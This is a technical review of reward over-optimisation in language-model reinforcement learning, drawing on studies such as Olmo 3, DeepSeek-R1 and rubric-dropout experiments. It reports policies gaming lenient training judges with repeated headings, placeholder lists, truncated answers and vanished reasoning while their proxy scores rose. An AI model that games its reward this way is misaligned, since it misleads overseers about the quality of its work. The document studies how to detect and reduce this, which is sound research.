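Benchmark scores can fall late in training even in runs that have no learned judge, so a late fall is a less clear warning of judge exploitation than it seems. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports scores on each of 15 benchmarks of questions about images, at every 100 steps for 1,000 steps. In one set of runs, the reward came from a program that compared each final answer with a key. In the other, it came from a rubric. For the checkable criteria, a language model extracted the relevant value from the answer and a program compared it with the target. For the rest, the language model gave no credit, half credit or full credit.

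On many benchmarks, the policies trained with the answer key improved early and then levelled off or declined. The policies trained with rubrics usually held their gains for longer or kept improving. At their best checkpoints, the answer-key policies averaged between 76.4 and 77.4, depending on which of the three datasets they were trained on, and the rubric policies averaged between 77.7 and 78.2. The average at the start was 73.5. The team picked the best checkpoints using the same 15 benchmarks, so the averages at those checkpoints are probably a little high.

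The answer-key runs had no judge, but an evaluator who saw only those runs might have diagnosed judge exploitation. This risk is why the pattern for over-optimisation includes the training judge's own score, and why a control run is so useful. The result is only weak evidence that judges are safe in long runs, because programs could check about 61% of the criteria in the data used to train the rubric grader.

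Benchmarks can peak at different points in training. In the rubric study, no single checkpoint combined all of the gains. In *Maco-RL*, all four benchmarks were above their starting scores at step 200, but each had peaked at step 130 or 150. The highest of 20 noisy scores is partly luck, but four peaks so close together suggest that something changed late in the run.

### Olmo 3 and Olmo 3.1

The Allen Institute for AI released Olmo 3 Think 32B after 750 steps of reinforcement learning. It then continued the same run to step 2,300, with further passes through the same prompts, and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think 32B. According to *Olmo 3*, the team stopped there because it ran out of computing time, although performance had not fully levelled off.

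The reward came from programs for some prompts and from a model judge for others. Of about 105,000 training prompts, 29% asked the policy to follow precise instructions, 29% were maths problems and 22% were programming tasks. Programs checked the answers to all of these. The other 20% were general chat, for which Qwen3 32B acted as the training judge and scored each answer between 0 and 1, sometimes with a reference answer for comparison.

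The table below starts with the judge-graded AlpacaEval, followed by benchmarks for the skills that programs rewarded, and then by other tasks.

| Benchmark | Start | Step 750 | Step 2,300 | Change to 750 | Change after 750 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 | −4.4 | −5.1 |
| IFEval | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 | +8.4 | +4.8 |
| IFBench | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 | +13.2 | +20.5 |
| MATH | 95.9 | 96.1 | 96.2 | +0.2 | +0.1 |
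| AIME 2024 | 76.0 | 76.8 | 80.6 | +0.8 | +3.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 | +1.8 | +5.6 |
| Omega | 45.2 | 50.6 | 53.4 | +5.4 | +2.8 |
| HumanEval+ | 91.6 | 91.4 | 91.5 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| MBPP+ | 67.2 | 68.0 | 68.3 | +0.8 | +0.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 | +1.6 | −0.2 |
| ZebraLogic | 74.5 | 76.0 | 80.1 | +1.5 | +4.1 |
| BigBench-Hard | 89.1 | 89.8 | 88.6 | +0.7 | −1.2 |
| AGIEval | 87.8 | 88.2 | 88.8 | +0.4 | +0.6 |
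| MMLU | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 | +0.2 | +1.0 |
| PopQA | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 | −5.1 | −1.0 |
| GPQA | 57.6 | 58.1 | 56.7 | +0.5 | −1.4 |
| Safety tests | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 | +3.5 | +14.8 |

The longer run clearly improved several checkable skills. The largest gain was 20.5 points on IFBench, which tests whether a model obeys exact constraints on its answer. Training used constraints from IFEval and a separate IFBench training set, but not the ones IFBench tests, so the gain suggests that the skill transfers to new constraints. The score on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles that was not a source of training prompts, rose by about five times the variation expected from repeated testing.

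AlpacaEval moved the other way, falling 9.5 points in total, which is also more than five times the variation expected from repeated testing. The policy ended at 69.1, its score before the preference training that preceded reinforcement learning. Almost half of the fall had happened by step 750, so someone who compared only the two released models would wrongly date the start of the problem to the extension. PopQA, which asks short factual questions and has an answer key, fell 5.1 points over the same 750 steps.

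The fall in AlpacaEval is evidence against the policy having learned tricks that work on language-model judges in general, since those should have raised the score. The policy could still have exploited errors peculiar to Qwen3 32B, which would raise the chat reward while another judge's score stayed flat or fell. But the fall does not establish this, because it could have come from training on the four-fifths of prompts that rewarded something else. To separate these explanations, an evaluator could have Qwen3 32B and an outside judge grade the same chat answers from all three checkpoints. Counting refusals would also help, because safety scores rose by 14.8 points after step 750 although safety was not one of the four training domains. A policy that refuses more often could score higher on safety tests and lower on AlpacaEval.

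A smaller experiment suggests that the program-checked rewards were the cause. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter model only on precise instructions, with no learned judge in the reward. As its IFEval score rose, its AlpacaEval score fell. A program can confirm that an answer has three paragraphs and avoids a certain word, but not that the answer is good. When the team trained on the full mixture, the model reached a similar IFEval score and kept a high AlpacaEval score. The team credits the judge's reward, so the learned judge seems to have protected quality here.

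The protection was unreliable. During reinforcement learning on mixed data, AlpacaEval rose by 1.5 points for the 7-billion-parameter Think model but fell by 2.4 for the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model, which answers without reasoning first. It fell by 9.9 for the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model, about as much as it did for Olmo 3.1 Think.

The team also compared training rewards. In each of chat, instruction following and maths, a policy trained only on that domain earned more reward than the policy trained on the mixture, but scored no better on the benchmarks. The team suggests that mixing domains reduces over-optimisation. Another possible explanation is that, after the same number of steps, the mixed run has trained less on each domain. Comparing the runs after equal numbers of prompts from a given domain would help to distinguish the two. Either way, ranking these runs by training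 reward would have favoured the single-domain ones without good reason.

### DeepSeek-R1

The Chinese developer DeepSeek describes a simpler case in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). When it trained a policy against a reward model for helpfulness, the reward rose while the policy did worse on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems.

To build the reward model, DeepSeek used an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, to compare each pair of answers four times, with the answers in random order. The developers kept only the 66,000 pairs with a clear winner and made sure the preferred and rejected answers were about the same length overall. These precautions address known biases, but they evidently did not make the reward safe to optimise for long.

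DeepSeek calls the result reward hacking. That is plausible, but two curves don't prove it, because a policy could become more helpful in conversation while getting worse at programming. An outside judge's scores on the helpfulness prompts would have been better evidence about exploitation. The cause hardly mattered for DeepSeek's decision, though, because further training was damaging an ability DeepSeek wanted to keep.

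DeepSeek responded by limiting the learned reward. The last reinforcement-learning stage for R1 ran for 1,700 steps and used preference rewards only in the final 400. For maths, programming and logic, DeepSeek used rule-based rewards instead of learned reward models. The helpfulness model graded only the final summary that a user would read, which reduced its influence on the reasoning.

The scores before and after that stage look much healthier than the two curves:

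| Benchmark | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 62.1 | 87.6 | +25.5 |
| Arena-Hard | 75.6 | 92.3 | +16.7 |
| IFEval | 78.1 | 83.3 | +5.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 78.1 | 79.8 | +1.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 64.6 | 65.9 | +1.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 71.2 | 71.5 | +0.3 |
| MMLU | 91.0 | 90.8 | −0.2 |
| Codeforces rating | 1746 | 2029 | +283 |

Codeforces improved this time, probably in part because the same stage rewarded correct programs. Scores on the two judge-graded benchmarks rose far more than scores on the answer-checked ones, which could mean that the policy got better at writing or at pleasing the judge. The gain on Arena-Hard is particularly weak evidence of better writing, because DeepSeek-V3 labelled the reward model's training data using Arena-Hard's prompt format. The policy was therefore trained to satisfy something close to the benchmark's own grading instructions.

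Human votes give some reassurance. On Chatbot Arena, where users choose between answers from two anonymous models, R1 shared first place in January 2025 after a correction for style. But those votes compare R1 with other developers' models, not with its own earlier checkpoint, so they cannot measure what the last stage added. A column of results at step 1,300, just before the preference rewards began, would have separated the effect of the final 400 steps from that of the earlier steps.

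### A broad rise from a judge's reward

Training against a judge can also improve skills that the judge never grades. In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026) describe a 30-billion-parameter model for English and eight Indian languages. In an unreleased experiment, they took a version already trained on checkable tasks and trained it further against a judge. The policy wrote 16 answers to each prompt. The judge compared each answer with its neighbours in a ring, which took 16 comparisons instead of the 120 needed for every pair.

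After 20 steps, the results included these changes:

| Benchmark | Change |
|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | +13.2 |
| Maths | +2.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | +5.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | +8.8 |
| MMLU | +5.8 |
| IndicMMLU-Pro | +6.3 |
| AGIEval | +5.5 |
| Instruction following in Indian languages | +4.4 |
| Extracting answers from passages, four benchmarks | −24 to −38 |
| FLORES-IN (translation) | −17 |

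Programs can score all of these benchmarks, so the gains are hard to explain as judge exploitation. Some may still come from better presentation, since the policy left fewer answers empty or unfinished on most of the benchmarks where the team checked. In an earlier part of the project, Raj and colleagues reproduced 94% of a 35-point gain on MATH just by changing how often the model put its answer in the expected box.

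Presentation also explains much of the loss on extraction. The policy still found the right words about as often, but put them in a sentence, and the scoring program penalised the extra words. The translation loss was more serious for users. When asked for English, the policy answered in English script 24.5% of the time, down from 98.6%, and it often copied the source text.

The team later trained this policy to match the word probabilities of the version it started from. This recovered 81% of the losses and kept all of the gain on MMLU-Pro and about three-quarters of the gains in programming and maths, so most of the damage could be separated from the improvement.

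Another part of the experiment shows how badly the top row of a grid can mislead. The judge saw only the policy's answers, not its reasoning. When the team added a bonus for the shortest reasoning, the average reasoning length fell from 6,020 characters to zero while the judge's score improved. A reward for staying near a target length still shortened the reasoning by 60% and lowered the AIME score by more than 25 points. The team eventually penalised only reasoning above a generous limit.

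Raj and colleagues kept the step-20 checkpoint to limit drift, although a different checkpoint scored higher with the judge. The same losses were still visible later in the run. They also moved the policy's weights further in the direction that judge training had taken them, without further training. This increased the losses on the four extraction benchmarks by 24% to 61%. Real training does not follow a straight line, so this only roughly approximates a longer run, but it supports the decision to stop early.

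## Following the training judge and an outside judge through a run

Few developers could afford to fill in a whole grid of benchmarks every 20 training steps, but they can usually fill in two of its rows that often: the scores that the training judge and an outside judge give to the same answers. With 30 checkpoints instead of three, an evaluator can see roughly when the two judges begin to disagree and which way each score is moving then.

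### The procedure

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, followed both judges through runs with rubric rewards. Adapted slightly, their procedure is:

1. Before the run, fix a set of prompts from outside the training data, with a rubric for each.
2. Every 20 steps or so, have the current policy answer all of them, and save the answers.
3. Have both judges grade every answer against the same rubric.
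4. Plot four quantities against the training step: the proxy score, the reference score, the gap between them, and the share of criteria that only the training judge credits. Yang and colleagues call this share overclaim.

They also tracked the reward on the training prompts, to make sure that any remedy they tried was not simply slowing the training down.

The test prompts need checking for overlap with the training data. Yang and colleagues tested their science policies on ResearchQA, a set of questions about research topics, but the training data came from the same source. Of the 703 test prompts, 335 also appeared in training. Excluding these 335 made the trends slightly stronger, so including them would have hidden part of the problem.

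The gap and the overclaim are closely related. A criterion widens the gap if only the training judge credits it and narrows the gap if only the outside judge does. When all criteria count equally,

gap = overclaim − underclaim

where underclaim is the share that only the outside judge credits. A steady gap could therefore hide growing disagreement in both directions. That did not happen here, because underclaim never exceeded 3.1%. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, also concludes that rubric judges err mostly by accepting too much.

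The reason not to use the better judge as the reward is its cost. The training judge, gpt-4o-mini, cost $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens. The outside judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, cost $3 and $15, or 20 to 25 times as much. The size of the science dataset implies about 64 prompts per training step, with 16 answers to each, so the training judge graded about 20,000 answers between evaluations. The outside judge graded 703 answers at each evaluation. At 20 times the price per answer, this adds about 70% to the judging bill, whereas using Claude for the reward would have multiplied the bill by at least 20.

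An evaluator can also use more judges on fewer prompts, for about the same number of gradings. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) graded only 300 prompts every 25 steps but used three outside judges.

### Rising and falling scores

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters with GRPO for 600 steps, a little over one pass through the data. They used HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult health prompts with rubrics written by physicians, to test the policies trained on medical prompts.

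For the 8-billion-parameter policy, both judges' scores on HealthBench-Hard rose together at first. The reference score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 points to 44 over the run. On ResearchQA, the reference score fell much more steeply, from a peak of 67.5% near step 200 to about 46% at step 600. The reward on the science training prompts still averaged 94.8% over the last 200 steps, so a developer watching only the reward would not have noticed either decline.

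These curves have the shape that Gao and colleagues measured for reward models, but measuring the fall from the highest of 30 noisy scores exaggerates it. On HealthBench-Hard, the average over steps 400 to 600 was only 3 points below the peak, and noise could explain some of that. On ResearchQA, it was 17 points below, far more than noise could explain.

### Dropping criteria at random

Yang and colleagues propose a remedy that targets generic criteria. Many of the training rubrics include criteria such as clear language or good organisation, and the same wording recurs across prompts. A policy can satisfy such a criterion on every prompt by opening each answer with a bulleted summary, whatever the rest of the answer contains.

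Rubric dropout removes a random share of each rubric's criteria from the reward at every step, always keeping at least three. The 16 answers to a prompt get the same reduced rubric so that GRPO can still compare them. Evaluation uses the full rubric.

Suppose one answer scores 4 points above its group's average on a single criterion, while another scores 1 point above average on each of four criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both answers have an average advantage of 2 points, but the standard deviation is 2 points for the first answer and 1 point for the second. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore gives the policy a noisier training signal than a broadly better answer. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

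The table shows the reference score at its peak and its average over steps 400 to 600.

| Benchmark and policy size | No dropout | 30% dropout | 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard, 8B | 31.2 → 28.2 | 30.9 → 29.2 | 31.5 → 30.1 |
| HealthBench-Hard, 4B | 27.9 → 23.2 | 28.0 → 23.9 | 28.8 → 26.2 |
| HealthBench-Hard, 1.7B | 19.8 → 16.3 | 20.1 → 18.0 | 19.8 → 16.3 |
| ResearchQA, 8B | 67.5 → 50.4 | 69.4 → 56.8 | 69.8 → 57.4 |
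| ResearchQA, 4B | 63.2 → 41.6 | 62.6 → 47.0 | 63.4 → 43.7 |
| ResearchQA, 1.7B | 50.3 → 34.4 | 53.6 → 36.8 | 52.3 → 37.8 |

Dropout left the peaks mostly unchanged and made the later decline smaller, but every policy trained with it still lost at least 12 points on ResearchQA. Dropout's advantage persisted when the team extended the 8-billion-parameter runs to two full passes through the data. A developer who kept the checkpoint at the peak would gain little from dropout, but it helps anyone who trains past the peak without noticing.

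The gains on HealthBench-Hard could easily be due to chance. Yang and colleagues ran almost every setting only once. One exception was the 4-billion-parameter medical policy with 50% dropout, which averaged 26.2% in the run shown above and 23.1% in another. The run without dropout averaged 23.2%, so the largest gain on this benchmark disappeared in the second run. The largest policy's gains of 6 to 7 points on ResearchQA are more convincing, although they also come from single runs.

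The training reward would not have helped anyone choose between these runs. For the 8-billion-parameter science policies, it averaged 94.8% without dropout and 95.7% with 50% dropout, while the reference scores were 7 points apart. On the medical prompts, it was slightly higher for the run without dropout.

### Why a constant bias cannot explain the curves

gpt-4o-mini plainly grades more leniently than Claude, so the size of the gap between their scores is a poor measure of exploitation. Yang and colleagues instead look at whether each judge's scores rise or fall during the run. If a judge always gives 20 points too many, its scores still rise and fall with true quality. A constant bias in either judge therefore cannot make one score fall while the other rises.

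The argument also works for judges that miss some good answers and pass some bad ones, if their error rates stay fixed. Lee and colleagues' formula then gives the change in a judge's score as its J times the change in true quality. If one judge has a J of 0.8 and the other 0.5, a 10-point rise in quality changes the gap between their scores by 3 points without any exploitation, so a widening gap is fairly weak evidence on its own. But J is positive for any judge that does better than guessing, so both scores must move in the same direction. If they move in opposite directions, the error rates of at least one judge have changed.

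When a rubric mixes different kinds of criteria, the proxy and reference scores can diverge even if both judges' error rates on each kind stay the same. For example, if the training judge checks layout well but can barely assess substance, a policy that improves its layout and neglects its substance could raise the proxy score and lower the reference score. I would still call that judge exploitation, because the policy gains by neglecting what the judge fails to check.

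### If the outside judge's errors change

The curves alone cannot show which judge's errors changed. As Yang and colleagues concede, the reference score would also fall if the policy kept giving equally good answers but adopted a style that Claude unfairly marks down. For that to explain the whole drop on ResearchQA, though, Claude would have to be wrongly rejecting, on balance, nearly a third of the criteria it had credited earlier.

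The team compared the two judges' verdicts on individual criteria at step 600. On ResearchQA, gpt-4o-mini credited 89.5% of the criteria for the 8-billion-parameter policy without dropout and 88.3% for the one with 50% dropout, while Claude credited 46.0% and 53.4%. Claude's verdicts on the two policies differed most on criteria that demand some analysis. For criteria asking for a comparison, it credited 41.9% without dropout and 55.9% with it, compared with 59.5% and 63.4% for criteria asking for an example.

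On HealthBench-Hard, dropout raised the score Claude gave the policy for awareness of the patient's context from 31.3% to 44.0%, but raised the communication score only from 35.4% to 35.9%. If Claude were only penalising the style of the policy trained without dropout, the communication score should have risen more than the context score.

The team also examined the answers and found that, late in training, the policy without dropout produced mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, which can satisfy criteria about structure but give the reader little information. On the science task, all of its late answers reached the length limit. Training judges may not penalise this. One small judge in Wang's experiment accepted 97% of the wrong answers that a length limit had cut off. Truncated answers are worse for the reader, so the truncation on the science task supports the view that quality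 really fell, although a higher limit might have recovered part of the loss.

These checks make a real decline likely, but neither measures Claude's error rates. To measure those, people would have to grade a sample of answers from the peak and from step 600.

An answer key can show how much an outside judge's errors change during training. Zhou trained Qwen3-4B on its own verdicts, which left its accuracy at about 20%, then had other models grade its answers to school maths problems without seeing the correct ones. Because accuracy had not risen, any rise in the pass rate came from grading errors. The pass rates below are calculated from Zhou's figures for how often each judge accepted right and wrong answers.

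| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | Overall pass rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (training judge) | 65% → 91% | 72% → 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% → 77% | 65% → 80% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% → 92% | 81% → 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% → 57% | 54% → 58% |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama, all must accept | 44% → 55% | 50% → 57% |

An evaluator using Gemma as the outside judge would have calculated a confirmed share of about 60% for a policy that had not improved at all. With Qwen3-14B, the share would have been about 75%. Some of the shares in *How2Everything* are close to these. The judge there compared each answer with an original procedure, which probably makes it harder to exploit. Zhou's result is still a good reason not to read a confirmed share as the share of a gain that is real.

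In Zhou's experiment, the outside judges became more lenient towards wrong answers as the policy trained, and the same happened in Liu and colleagues' runs with reasoning judges. This leniency raises the reference score, whereas the objection to Yang and colleagues' result requires an outside judge that becomes harsher. Training that makes bad answers convincing to one judge tends to make them convincing to similar judges, but there is less reason to expect it to make good answers look bad. A falling reference score is therefore better evidence of a real decline than a rising one is of a real improvement.

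When a question has a single right answer, the evaluator can make the outside judge harder to fool by requiring it to commit to its own answer before using the policy's. Zhou found that a judge told to recompute the solution still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers, while one that had to commit first accepted 1.2%. This doesn't help with essays or advice, which have no single answer to commit to.

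### A program as the reference

For some tasks, a program can replace the outside judge. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used one to measure how much policies exploited three judges. The policies were computer-use agents, which operate software by looking at screenshots, clicking and typing. The tasks came from OSWorld, a benchmark whose programs inspect the final state of the computer.

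The team trained Qwen3-VL-8B separately on browser, presentation and operating-system tasks for 75 steps. The judge that supplied the reward and OSWorld's program each gave a verdict on every training attempt. The table shows the average changes across the three kinds of task, in percentage points. SeekJudge, the team's own judge, asks questions about one screenshot at a time. CUAJudge and OS-Themis are earlier judges.

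| Source of the reward | Rise in its own pass rate | Rise in the program's pass rate | Share confirmed | Own rate minus program's, start → end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUAJudge | +30.1 | +5.1 | 17% | −7.4 → +17.7 |
| SeekJudge | +13.7 | +9.5 | 69% | +8.2 → +12.4 |
| OS-Themis | +7.9 | +5.0 | 63% | −16.9 → −13.9 |
| The program itself | +16.0 | +16.0 | 100% | 0 → 0 |

Before training, CUAJudge passed fewer attempts than the program did, so an evaluator comparing the two would have had little reason to expect that CUAJudge would soon pass far too many. SeekJudge passed too many from the start, but the excess grew by only 4.2 points. As with Yang and colleagues' judges, the change in the gap between judge and program was more informative than the size of the gap.

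The program's pass rate rose under all three judges, so the CUAJudge runs show judge exploitation without over-optimisation, at least on average and within 75 steps.

On separate test tasks, which the program also scored, the policies trained with SeekJudge succeeded 31.6% of the time, compared with 25.1% for CUAJudge and 30.2% for the program itself. Given the variation Wan and colleagues measured between repeated runs, SeekJudge's lead over CUAJudge is about four standard errors, while its lead over the program is less than one. OS-Themis had a confirmed share almost as high as SeekJudge's, but the policies trained with it succeeded only 25.6% of the time, so a high confirmed share doesn't mean that the policy learned much.

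The comparison probably favors SeekJudge somewhat. Before training, the team fitted SeekJudge's reward scores to the program's verdicts on about 1,000 attempts by the untrained models, which made SeekJudge more likely to agree with the program later.

The program also makes mistakes, since a rule written in advance can reject a valid solution that nobody anticipated. In a separate set of about 1,000 attempts, rule-based checks disagreed with a strong judge on 71. A person who did not know which verdict came from which agreed with the judge on 48, or about 5% of the attempts. Errors at that rate might explain the 4.2 points of SeekJudge's gain that the program did not confirm, but not the 25 unconfirmed points of CUAJudge's gain.

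### Moving the peak

Following a reference score through a long run can also show whether a better reward postpones the decline. *Chasing the Tail* compares rubrics in this way. GPT-4.1 wrote an initial rubric for each prompt. For the refined versions, the team collected answers from stronger models, and GPT-4.1 revised the criteria to distinguish the two answers that scored highest under the current rubric. In one medical case, two answers tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion requiring urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one of them met. The most thorough version repeated this step with answers from a varied set of models.

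GPT-4.1-mini then applied the rubrics as the training judge for Qwen3-8B-Base. In long runs on health and finance prompts, policies trained with the initial rubrics, or with rubrics refined on a single pair of answers, peaked early and then declined quickly. Policies trained with the most thoroughly refined rubrics held their gains until late in the run, then declined.

This fits the study's theoretical analysis, in which errors among the top-scoring answers do the most damage once the policy has moved far from its start. On pairs of answers from a fairly strong model, the initial rubrics matched GPT-4.1's preference only 40.3% of the time, counting ties as errors, and the most thoroughly refined rubrics matched it 47.9% of the time. On pairs from a weaker model, the figures were 66.2% and 69.8%. A developer who tested a rubric only on the untrained policy's answers would therefore have greatly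 overestimated its reliability later in the run.

Unlike dropout, refinement also raised the win rates that the policies reached. On health prompts in the main runs, the win rate against Qwen3-8B rose from 21.7% with the initial rubrics to 34.4% with the most refined ones. On finance prompts, it rose from 37.2% to 49.6%.

GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged those comparisons. The team used the same model for both so that differences in preferences between the rubric writer and the final judge could not confuse the results. But this makes GPT-4.1 a poor outside judge, because it may overlook the same faults in an answer that it missed when writing the rubric. Even so, the win rates it reported fell late in training. Scores followed the same pattern on HealthBench and on PRBench, a similar benchmark for finance, both of which use rubrics written by experts.

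## Telling judge errors from gaps in the rubric

When a training judge and an outside judge grade the same answers against the same rubric, they can disagree only about whether the answers meet it. Neither can penalise a fault that the rubric doesn't cover. If a rubric awards points for each symptom an answer lists and has no criterion about accuracy or length, even an excellent judge will give full marks to a rambling answer that lists every symptom but contains several mistakes. In a table of benchmark changes, this can look like judge error, because the proxy score rises while the answers become no more useful. A better judge would reduce judge error but wouldn't fix this problem, because it would still apply the incomplete rubric.

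Mahmoud and colleagues, at the AI data company Scale AI, separated judge errors from gaps in the rubric. They changed the judge but kept the rubric to find the errors, and had the judges work without the rubric to find the gaps.

### Counting credits that the judge should not have given

The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts. Language models wrote a rubric for each prompt. In each subject, one run used a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong one, gpt-oss-120b. Every 25 steps, a panel of three outside judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded answers to 300 test prompts. A criterion counted toward the reference score only if all three judges credited it.

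On the untrained model's answers, gpt-oss-120b agreed with the panel's majority on 92.1% of criteria in both subjects, while GPT-4o-mini agreed on 82.9% in medicine and 75.8% in science. The untrained model met only about 29% of the medical criteria. GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3% of all medical criteria and failed to credit 6.8% that were met, so nearly a third of the credits it gave in medicine were wrong even before training.

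To follow such errors through a run, the team defined an exploitation rate. It covers only the criteria that the training judge credits at the current checkpoint and did not credit at the previous one:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

Suppose a rubric for a question about a blood-pressure drug has these five invented criteria:

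| Criterion | Weight | Training judge, step 100 | Training judge, step 125 | Panel members crediting it, step 125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the type of drug | 4 | Met | Met | 3 of 3 |
| Gives the starting dose | 5 | Not met | Met | 3 of 3 |
| Explains why to test potassium | 3 | Not met | Met | 0 of 3 |
| Lists two side effects | 2 | Not met | Met | 1 of 3 |
| Says when to see a doctor | 1 | Met | Not met | 0 of 3 |

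The newly credited criteria are the dose, the potassium test and the side effects, with a total weight of 10. The panel unanimously rejects only the potassium criterion, which has a weight of 3, so the rate is 3/10, or 30%. A majority rule would also reject the side effects criterion and give 50%, so requiring unanimity makes the measure conservative.

The share of new credit that is wrong can rise as real gains run out, even if the judge makes no more errors than before. If one interval adds 60 points of correct credit and 40 of wrong credit, and a later one adds 20 correct and 40 wrong, the wrong share rises from 40% to 67%. An evaluator should therefore plot the number of wrong points in each interval as well as their share.

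Under GPT-4o-mini, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The policies trained with GPT-4o-mini improved at first. In medicine, their reference score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450.

Scores on HealthBench, whose rubrics come from physicians, showed a similar pattern. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the medical policy's score rose from 21.4% to a peak of 29.3% at step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. With gpt-oss-120b, it reached 31.9% at step 350 and was still 31.6% at step 450. With only 1,000 prompts, the fall in the GPT-4o-mini run could partly be chance, but the final gap of almost 4 points between the two runs is more convincing.

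The team trained only one seed per configuration, so part of any difference between runs could be luck. Runs with 14- and 32-billion-parameter policies provide some reassurance because, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

The panel can be wrong too. The team compared each judge's verdicts with those of medical and science experts on about 3,200 criteria per subject, using a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria. Panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. gpt-oss-120b scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5. This test therefore gives no reason to trust the panel over gpt-oss-120b when they disagree, and some of the credits that the panel rejected in the strong-judge runs may have been correct.

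The expert test also used answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, which nobody had trained against these judges. Requiring three models to agree also helps less when their errors are correlated. At the correlation Kohli measured, three judges are equivalent to only about 1.7 independent ones. Still, panel errors could explain the rise under GPT-4o-mini only if they increased during training.

### What the judges wrongly accepted

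Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrong credits into three kinds. The examples here are invented.

- **Partly met criteria (36.0%).** The criterion asks for a drug's dose and its main side effect, and the judge accepts an answer that gives only the dose.
- **Unstated content (34.6%).** The criterion asks for a warning against driving, and the judge infers one from a remark that the drug causes drowsiness.
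- **Loose matching (29.4%).** The criterion asks how a vaccine produces immunity, and the judge accepts a general paragraph about vaccines.

GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many wrong credits as gpt-oss-120b, but the proportions of each error type were nearly the same for both judges and barely changed during training. Some of these errors might be avoidable without a new judge, for instance by splitting a criterion with two requirements into two criteria. The classification depends on the panel, since GPT-5.4 described each failure on the assumption that the panel was right.

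In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) tested more directly whether judges credit content that an answer doesn't state. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that satisfied it. GPT-4o-mini still credited the criterion in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 instead deleted only generic statements and kept the required content, GPT-4o-mini credited the criterion in 93.1% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 95.0%. GPT-4o-mini's credit therefore depended little on whether the required content was there.

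In one of their cases, a patient asks how often to have checkups after receiving a stent and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the answer to ask where the patient lives. The policy only notes that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the requirement as met.

A deletion test like this takes little enough work to run before training. It doesn't need a panel to decide whether the content is present, but someone should check a sample of the edits to confirm that the deletions are complete.

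### A check that uses only the policy

Using three frontier models to grade 300 answers takes 900 gradings at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a measure that needs no judge, the self-internalisation gap, which compares the policy's writing with and without access to the rubric.

1. Put the rubric in the policy's instructions and have it write ten answers to each of 300 prompts.
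2. Calculate the average log-probability per token that the policy gives each answer with the rubric present.
3. Remove the rubric and calculate the same average for the same answers.
4. Subtract the average with the rubric from the average without it, then average the result over all answers.

In symbols,

Δ = average of [ℓ(y | x) − ℓ(y | x, C)]

where x is the prompt, C is the rubric, y is an answer written with the rubric present, and ℓ is the average log-probability per token. The result is normally negative, and −Δ estimates a KL distance per token between the policy with the rubric and the policy without it.

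If Δ is −0.30, removing the rubric lowers the probability of a typical token to exp(−0.30), or 74%, of its value with the rubric. If Δ later rises to −0.20, the figure is 82%, so what the policy writes without the rubric is now closer to what it would write with it. If Δ then stops rising while the proxy score continues to climb, the policy is probably raising its score by some means other than following the rubric.

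Within each of the four runs, Δ had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the reference score, but two curves that rise quickly and then flatten will usually correlate strongly. The timing of the peaks is better evidence that Δ tracks the reference score. In every run, Δ peaked within 100 steps of the reference score, whereas the proxy score peaked at or near the last checkpoint.

The method doesn't need the panel, but the policy still has to write 3,000 answers per checkpoint. The method also depends on the policy writing good answers when it sees the rubric. The team checked this in the two weak-judge runs, where the reference scores of those answers stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 in medicine and between 0.65 and 0.69 in science.

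Even the untrained model scored 0.75 in medicine when it could see the rubric, about twice the highest score the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini reached without seeing the rubric. The model could already do most of what the rubrics required, so training may largely have taught it to guess those requirements.

### Taking the rubric away

To look for gaps in the rubric, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the starting model with the final policy from the strong-judge medical run. The panel of three models preferred the final policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when judging with the rubric, but preferred the starting model's answers on 78.4% when judging without it.

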